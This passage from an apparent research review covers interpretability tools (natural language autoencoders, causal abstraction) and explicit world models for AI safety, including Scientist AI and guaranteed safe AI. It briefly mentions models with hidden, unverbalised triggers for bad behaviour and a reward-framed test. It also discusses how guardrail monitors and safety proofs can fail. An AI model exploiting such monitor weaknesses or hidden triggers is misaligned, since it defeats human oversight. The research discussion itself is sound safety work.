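Both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude. The verbalizer then generates several descriptions of the same activations, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that help the reconstructor reproduce those activations most closely. The reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60 to 80 per cent after the second.

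These descriptions have led to discoveries that people could check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they found such examples in the data.

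They also edited descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. In a description from the end of a line of verse, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, and the model's next line rhymed on the new theme about half the time. In another test, the model had to give an odd number, although its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers more common. This result is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not contain the answer it produced.

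Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activations. If the verbalizer always wrote "Rome" for Paris and "Paris" for Rome, the reconstructor could learn the swap and make no errors. They accept that the edited state affects the model's choice, but think it could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

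A secret code of this kind seems unlikely so far, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the verbalizer does invent details. It may correctly say that a text is about a Korean dynasty and then name a king the text never mentions. Training can reward this because the king's name still gives the reconstructor correct information about the dynasty.

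In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four released autoencoders and found that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet a language model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, but Lek and colleagues found that it rose in all three models they trained.

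Some of the unsupported claims may still be true of the model. For example, the text can't support a claim that the model plans to end the next line with "rabbit", because the model hasn't written that line yet. Comparing claims with the text therefore can't settle the most important ones, which are about what the model is planning or has inferred. But false claims about things people can check are a good reason to be cautious about the others.

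The reconstructor also doesn't reliably distinguish true details from false ones. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used it to score descriptions by how closely they reproduced the real activations. The right description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself containing one false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time in a sample of 35, which is 1.5 standard errors above chance. The test covers one released autoencoder and treats the original description as true, though that description may also contain false claims.

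In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by rewarding true statements and penalizing false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they did it only for the last 50 rounds. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead reconstructed the source text from the activations and had a separate model answer questions about the result. They report recovering up to 9.3 percentage points more details than the best earlier method. Both methods reward agreement with the text, so they may help less with claims about the model's own reasoning.

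A description should also offer something that a reader couldn't get from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that earlier methods for describing activations did not do this on some tasks. But Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, was better at judging when a book was written or what a writer's native language was when it read descriptions of its own activations instead of the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable reader could get the information without the descriptions.

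*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help predict how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited the prompt. An AI agent with access to the conversation made predictions with and without a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools may still suggest causes that nobody had considered, as in the Russian case, but someone then has to confirm them by other means.

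### Swapping hidden values

Causal abstraction tests an explanation of how several named quantities work together. The explanation is a causal model, a set of named variables with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones. A causal model for adding three numbers a, b and c might first compute S = a + b and then output S + c. A network that always adds correctly might work this way, but it might instead add b and c first, or add all three at once.

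In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed using interchange interventions to tell such networks apart. A researcher chooses the activations that supposedly hold S and runs the network on two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7). She then reruns it on the first input, replacing the chosen activations with those from the second. If those activations hold S, the network should add 4 + 5 = 9 from the second input to 3 from the first and output 12.

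| What the chosen activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The whole sum | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

All five networks give the correct answers, 6 and 16, before the swap, but only the first behaves like the causal model afterward. One pair of inputs isn't always enough to distinguish them. If the second input were (4, 2, 7), the prediction would be 6 + 3 = 9, and swapping in activations that hold only a would also give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report how often the network's output matches the prediction.

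A variable can share neurons with other variables. Geiger and colleagues later developed a method that learns a rotation of a layer's axes and swaps values along the new axes. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used an extension of this method to study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether a price lay between two limits. They found two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit, which still worked when they changed the inputs and instructions.

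### Training a network to pass the test

A designer can also use these swaps to train a network. Interchange intervention training chooses in advance which activations should hold each variable, then minimises

error on ordinary inputs + λ × error after swaps

where λ sets the weight of the second term. For the pair of inputs above, the target after swapping S is 12. If the network outputs 9, training adjusts its weights to bring the answer closer to 12.

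Unlike a concept bottleneck, which trains a unit to have the right value, this method trains it to have the right effect, and so discourages some kinds of leakage. Suppose the unit for S holds a + b + 0.1c, and the rest of the network supplies the other 0.9c. The network still answers every ordinary input correctly, but the swap gives 9.7 + 2.7 = 12.4 instead of 12.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022). In one, a picture contained four handwritten digits, and the digit in one corner determined which of the other three was the answer. The other two were following instructions to move around a grid and judging whether one sentence implies another. In all three, interchange intervention training gave better results than adding training examples or training the network to predict the intermediate variables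 as an extra task. Networks trained this way also matched the causal models more closely.

Swapping the chosen activations doesn't reveal whether another part of the network also affects the answer. Rohan Gupta and colleagues dealt with this in *InterpBench* (2024) by also swapping activations outside the planned mechanism and penalising any effect on the output. They used this to build small transformers with known mechanisms, which researchers can use to test interpretability methods.

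Somebody has to write the causal model before a designer can use this method. This is possible for arithmetic or a puzzle with four digits, but nobody has a causal model of everything a language model does. A designer could apply the method to one part of a larger task, but the names would then cover only that part.

### Several explanations can pass

More than one explanation of a network can score highly after swaps. Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three hidden neurons and then adds them all at once. We can rotate the axes of the hidden layer so that, apart from scale, they measure a + b, a − b and c. For the input (1, 2, 3), the values along these axes are 3, −1 and 3. If we replace the first value with 9, which is a + b for the input (4, 5, 7), the neurons become 4, 5 and 3. The output is then 12, as we would expect if the network computed a + b first and then added c.

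Another rotation gives axes for a, b + c and b − c. Replacing b + c with 12 changes the neurons to 1, 5.5 and 6.5. The output is then 13, as expected if the network computes a + (b + c). The same network passes both tests for every pair of inputs, even though it never adds two of the numbers before adding the third. The second swap creates a state that no whole-number input could produce, so the test depends partly on how the network behaves in states that don't occur in normal use.

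Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They used networks small enough to let them list every candidate explanation, and trained them on logical functions such as "exactly one of A and B is true". One algorithm for this function checks that at least one of A and B is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether A is true without B or B is true without A.

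The researchers tried two common strategies. They first looked for circuits in the network that reproduced its behaviour, and found several, each of which could have several interpretations. They then tested possible algorithms against the network using interchange interventions. Several algorithms matched, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. These results concern tiny networks and simple functions. A larger network has more parts in which to find a match, though a harder task may rule out more algorithms. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it.

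Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the mapping between activations and variables can be any function, however complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has activations that can produce each possible output. The activations then contain everything about the input, so the mapping can calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After the swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. Because the mapping does these calculations, the network could match the algorithm and still reach its own answers in some other way.

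This can happen in practice too. Sutter and colleagues applied flexible mappings to language models with random weights, which cannot complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. After swaps, the models' outputs still matched those of an algorithm for this task 100 per cent of the time.

Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations. This rules out many of these false matches, but it assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, and some networks may not. It also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since both explanations of the adding network used rotations.

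In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the question with generalisation. A mapping fitted to one set of inputs should keep working on others, including unfamiliar ones. Testing it on new inputs would expose a mapping that had only memorised its examples. The test wouldn't help choose between the two explanations of the adding network, because both are right about every new input.

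Preferring the shortest description helps there. "Add the three neurons" is shorter than either alternative and needs no rotation. A description that relies on a flexible mapping would have to include that mapping, which might be longer than the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also connect understanding with compression, but they note that a zip file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand. They also want an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer as well as its outputs. But length depends on which operations count as simple, so two researchers could still disagree about which description is shorter.

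### Concepts that have no word

All these tests need an explanation that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks which generalise use algorithms humans can understand, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Even if it is true, some concepts in those algorithms may not have names yet.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) proposed inventing words and teaching them to models. To teach a model a word, they add one vector to its table of tokens and train only that vector, on examples of answers that show the intended property. Because the other weights stay fixed, the word has to make use of what the model can already do. One of their words controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

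In a follow-up study, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe what their new words meant. They tested each description causally, by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. Some of the synonyms the models offered seemed unrelated to the new words when people read them, but changed the models' behaviour in a similar way.

These experiments show that people can give models new words. They show less clearly that people can learn new concepts from models, because length and variety already have names. There is some evidence from chess that people can learn such concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. Afterwards, the grandmasters chose the program's moves more often in similar positions. They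 had learned from examples, without needing names for the concepts, but the evidence is weak because the study had only four players and no comparison group.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studies the parts of a model's internal state that the model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the concepts a model is ready to express. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output would change after a small change in each activation. The lens averages the effects on later outputs over many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. Some of these effects depend on the context. For example, an activation for "Texas" may make "Austin" more likely when the question is about capitals and "oil" more likely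 when it is about industry. Averaging should leave the effect common to many contexts, such as making the word "Texas" itself more likely.

The researchers found a set of representations that they called the J-space. They argue that it resembles the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that a small part of what the human brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest remains automatic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space lies in a band of middle layers. Both neuroscientists helped develop the theory, and they discussed the J-space work with one of the researchers while it was in progress.

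If this account is right, asking a model about its own state would miss most of its processing. But a concept that a model can't report may still be easy for people to name. For example, a sparse model detected nested lists using the average number of opening brackets, a quantity that researchers could describe without any report from the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention the more worrying possibility that a model has a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that it can't put into words, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations.

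## Explicit models written or queried by neural networks

A researcher can leave a neural network opaque and keep the named parameters in a separate explicit model, such as a set of equations, a probabilistic model or a computer program. The network might write the explicit model, which can then run without the network. Or it might estimate quantities from an existing model when calculating them exactly would take too long.

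When a neural network writes an explicit model, people can check the model by reading it, running it, deleting parts of it and comparing its predictions with new data, even if the process that produced it is opaque. When a network instead answers questions about an explicit model, its answers may be wrong even if the model is right, so someone has to compare them with exact answers on cases small enough to calculate.

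### A model of choice with two parameters

Psychologists often study learning with a "bandit" task, named after gambling machines, in which a person repeatedly chooses among a few options whose rewards change over time. The standard model keeps a number Q for each option, an estimate of the reward to expect from it. After the person chooses an option and receives a reward r,

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

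The parameter α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2, Q is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the new Q is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A second parameter, β, controls how noisy the choices are. With two options, the log-odds of choosing A over B are β(Q_A − Q_B). If Q_A is 0.6 and Q_B is 0.5, a β of 5 gives A a probability of 62 per cent, and a β of 50 gives it 99 per cent.

If someone keeps choosing the same option, this rule gives the latest reward a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Older rewards therefore count for less, but they can never count against the option.

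Recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one trial to the next, often predict choices better than standard models do. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, trained them on the choices of healthy people and patients with depression. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, compared the two approaches on 862 people choosing among four options. The best standard model, which had six parameters, predicted 60.6 per cent of choices by people whose data had not been used to fit it. A recurrent network predicted 68.3 per cent, and guessing would give 25 per cent.

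Eckstein and colleagues then built hybrids to find out what the standard model lacked. Replacing its equations with small networks that received the same variables raised the figure only to 60.8 per cent, so a better formula for updating Q would hardly have helped. Adding a separate memory of past rewards and choices raised it to 68.3 per cent, the same as the recurrent network. In this hybrid, the new Q does not depend on the old Q, so it is no longer the running estimate that psychologists usually call Q.

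The networks can be small. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with one to four units outperformed more than 30 classical models at predicting animals' choices. But they needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject to do so. In one task, first training a large network on all the subjects, then training a tiny one to imitate it for each subject, reduced the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350.

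### Searching for programs

A language model can write thousands of new models of how people and animals choose, so researchers can search for one that fits as well as a neural network but consists of named variables. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, did this with FunSearch, a method first used on problems in mathematics. The language model receives a few existing Python programs and writes a modified version. Another program fits the new version's parameters to each subject's choices and scores it on choices left out of the fitting. Later prompts then include the high-scoring programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which introduced FunSearch, describes the language model as little more than a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. Unlike most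 symbolic regression, the search is not limited to a fixed list of operations.

For each of the three species they studied, Castro and colleagues found programs that predicted choices better than the best hand-written model. It is less clear whether the programs matched a neural network. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the rat data, a simple neural network significantly outperformed both the hand-written model and the discovered programs. The discovered programs were also better when the prompt described the data and suggested reinforcement learning, the theory behind the Q rule. The language model's prior knowledge evidently helps, but *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that it also brings in biases from the training data.

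In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers closed most of the gap with a more powerful search. They scored each model by the typical probability it gave to the subject's actual choice. The table shows differences in this score, in percentage points, for programs selected only for their fit.

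| Subjects | Program compared with hand-written model | Program compared with recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, simple task | +0.50 | no significant difference |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |
| Fruit flies | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys | +0.47 | +1.0 |

The monkey result is weak evidence about networks in general, because the network did worse there than even the hand-written model, probably for lack of data.

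The programs that matched the network were also far too complicated to understand. By a standard measure based on the number of variables and operations, they were on average 12.7 times as complex as the hand-written models. Kasenberg and colleagues ran a second search for simpler programs that kept at least 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the improvement in fit. The programs from the 50 per cent search were simpler than the hand-written models and easy to follow, but the researchers often could not fully understand those from the 90 per cent search.

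The amount of searching varies widely. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) describes a method that tries only 30 programs, three in each of ten rounds, while Kasenberg and colleagues ran each search for 100,000 steps. A few good guesses can sometimes replace a long search. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) reports that a model with five proposals from a neural network fitted human performance far better than an older method that searched up to 500,000 programs, in experiments where people had to work out hidden rules for transforming lists.

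### Checking the program and its names

The language model also chooses the names. The discovered programs contain variables called "learning rate" and "q-values", and Kasenberg and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the simplified programs to make them more readable. They checked that each rewritten program gave the same outputs as before on random inputs, but this check doesn't test whether the names are accurate.

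The researchers deleted or simplified each operation in the programs for human choices in turn. They found that they could replace the update for the chosen option, which looked misleadingly like the standard Q rule, with one that overwrites the old value with the latest reward. In the standard model, this would mean setting α to 1, which takes Q from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0.6. The values of the options not chosen drifted towards an average of recent rewards.

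Together, these rules predict that a high reward on the last trial should make people repeat their choice, but earlier high rewards should make them switch, because those rewards have raised the values of the other options while the chosen option's value has been overwritten. The standard rule predicts that earlier rewards also encourage repetition. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for the pattern in the human data and found it. This is a success for a readable model because nobody had designed the search to find that pattern, although the evidence comes from the same experiment as the programs. They caution that the model may not match the brain's mechanism, and that the best test would be a new experiment.

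A program can also score well by using data that should not be available when it makes a prediction. In Python, for example, data[-1] means the last entry in a list, so a careless line of code can let the prediction for the first trial depend on the final one. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built an automatic check for this. It alters the data from trials after a given one and rejects any program whose prediction for that trial changes. It also rejects programs that use the choice they are supposed to predict.

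Kwon and colleagues also check for redundant parameters. Suppose a program multiplies every reward by a "reward sensitivity" before updating Q, and every Q starts at zero. Doubling the sensitivity doubles every Q, and halving β then gives exactly the same choices. The data determine only the product of the two parameters, so neither is identifiable. Kwon and colleagues flag parameters that are strongly correlated with each other, or that barely differ between people, and have the language model remove or merge them.

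The resulting models still fitted better than the standard ones in tests of planning, learning and memory. On a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the planning models averaged about 221, compared with 255 for the best hand-written model. Without the check for cheating, the models tended to break the rules of the task, and their parameters correlated less consistently with separate psychological measures of the same people. These correlations test whether a parameter's name is accurate more directly than fit does, because a parameter called "planning" should correlate with planning outside the experiment.

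A program that reproduces a person's behaviour exactly may not be the rule the person used. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles in which people infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept the edited programs that produced that answer when run. This reproduced 49 per cent of the errors, compared with about a quarter when they tried all 16 million single-line changes on part of the data. But for a typical error they could reproduce, they found two different programs, and running them does not show which rule, if either, the person followed.

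### Asking a network for the parameters

A network can also estimate the parameters of a model that people wrote. In *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on artificial learners that followed the Q rule. The network takes a sequence of choices and rewards and returns values for parameters such as the learning rate, which may change from trial to trial.

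The estimates are easy to check on additional artificial learners, because their true parameters are known. This check does not test whether people follow the Q rule. If a person overwrote old values instead, the network would still return a learning rate for their choices, and that rate might seem to drift for no reason.

### Simulators written as code

A code world model is a program, written by a language model, that simulates an environment such as a game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions the program needs, which return the state after a move, the legal moves, whose turn it is, what each player can see, and the final payoffs. An ordinary search program can then try many sequences of moves in the simulator and choose a promising one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early system, WorldCoder,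 in which the language model builds the simulation instead of simulating the world itself.

This separation prevents one kind of error from building up. If a network predicts each next state correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 50 moves in a sequence right only 61 per cent of the time. A correct program makes no such errors, however long the game. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, adds that people can inspect the code, replay it exactly and verify it without the language model.

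*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a language model the written rules of a game and some recorded play, and has it write code that simulates the game. A player that combines this simulator with search matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The player's moves are guaranteed to be legal if the code is correct, but winning games is only indirect evidence that it is.

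Testing against recorded games can miss a mistake in a rare rule. If a rule matters on one move in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that a test on 500 recorded moves won't include it, and a test needs about 3,000 moves to have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. The search makes such a mistake more serious than its rarity suggests, because it looks for the moves with the highest simulated payoff, and a move may have a high payoff only because of a bug.

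Card games are harder because players cannot see the whole state. The simulator needs another function, which takes what a player has seen and draws a complete history that could have led to it, including the other players' hidden cards. Replaying that history checks whether it produces the same observations. But the function must also draw histories with the right probabilities, because one that always gave the opponent a weak hand would pass this check and still lead the player to bad decisions.

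Writing the simulator also takes a lot of computation, since these systems repeatedly write, correct and query their programs, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes. Games are a favourable case because somebody has usually written down the complete rules. In *Code World Model* (2026), an agent keeps the state of a visual world in code and a video network turns that state into pictures, so the world's appearance stays in the black box. The *Landscape* overview also mentions a language model from Meta's FAIR team that learned to predict what happens when Python code runs. This is also world modelling, but the knowledge is in the network's weights and there is no separate simulator to read.

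### Scientist AI

Two proposals for AI safety would use explicit models for much larger questions. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the first, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would be a set of theories with a probability for each, and its inference machine would use those theories to give the probability of any answer to any question. The variables in the theories would be statements a person could read, such as "the valve is leaking".

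Suppose one theory, with a probability of 0.8, gives a planned action a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, and another, with a probability of 0.2, gives it a 60 per cent chance. The overall probability is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128

or about 13 per cent. A system that consulted only the likelier theory would report 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action if the probability of harm is too high. With a limit of 5 per cent, the action would go ahead under the single theory and not under the two combined.

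The world model has to come from real observations, but the inference machine can be trained on examples simulated from the theories, so the amount of training is limited by computation instead of data. Training a network on artificial learners to estimate learning rates works the same way.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues set a stricter goal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that determines whether the system meets the specification in the world model.

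For example, an AI system might control the water flowing into a tank that has room for 10 more litres. The specification is that the tank must not overflow. In the world model, at most 2 litres a minute can flow in, and the system can close the valve every 4 minutes. The verifier calculates that no more than 8 litres can arrive in that time, so the tank cannot overflow. If the pipe can actually deliver 3 litres a minute, 12 litres can arrive and the tank can overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake.

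The verifier cannot detect this. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that any proof of safety depends on a model of the world. It accepts that this also applies to its own proposed alternative, an "Engineer AI" whose proofs people would check without using AI. Wentworth's objection to labels is more serious here because a false claim about "maximum inflow" is now used to support a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model should be deliberately pessimistic where possible, covering more outcomes than can occur. In the tank, the designer could assume an inflow of 4 litres a minute. The guarantee would then hold despite the mistake about the pipe, but the system would have to be able to close the valve every 2.5 minutes. This is ordinary engineering practice, and it works when somebody can measure the pipe. A pessimistic limit is much harder to identify for the effect of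 a persuasive message on a million readers.

### Size and approximation

Byrnes's argument that a detailed model of the world would be too long to read applies to both proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model needn't be complete, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. A model of the water tank, for example, can leave out nearly everything else in the world. I find this convincing for a system with a narrow job, but it helps little with Scientist AI, which is supposed to answer any question. People could read the theories behind a particular answer but not the whole model, so they would have to trust that the system had not left out a relevant theory.

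Bengio and colleagues protect against a mistaken world model mainly by keeping several theories. This works if at least one reasonably probable theory is right about the danger. If all the theories leave out the same effect, averaging them will not restore it, just as more measurements did not correct the efficiency of the simple machine.

The inference machine adds errors of its own. In the example above, the network might estimate 3 per cent instead of 13 because its simulated practice contained few similar cases, and the guardrail would then allow the action. Reading the theories would not reveal this error. More practice should reduce such errors, as Bengio and colleagues argue, and simulation can produce as many rare cases as needed, but someone has to know which cases to simulate, and the network's answers can be checked against exact ones only for small problems. Bengio and colleagues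 also acknowledge that approaches with a separate world model have done best in games and simulations, where the model is given, and have generally been less successful where the system has to learn it.

*AI and World Models* notes that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both the world model and the inference machine. The named statements would then be quantities that a network computes, much like the scores in a concept bottleneck. The value computed for "the valve is leaking" could depend on something that usually accompanies a leak instead of on the leak itself.

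In 2026, work on learned world models with guarantees was still at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision of learned world models that are open to formal analysis, and cites partial results, including methods that measure how far a simplified model departs from the detailed one it summarises. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe, because errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. No system that acts in the open world seems to have the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues describe.
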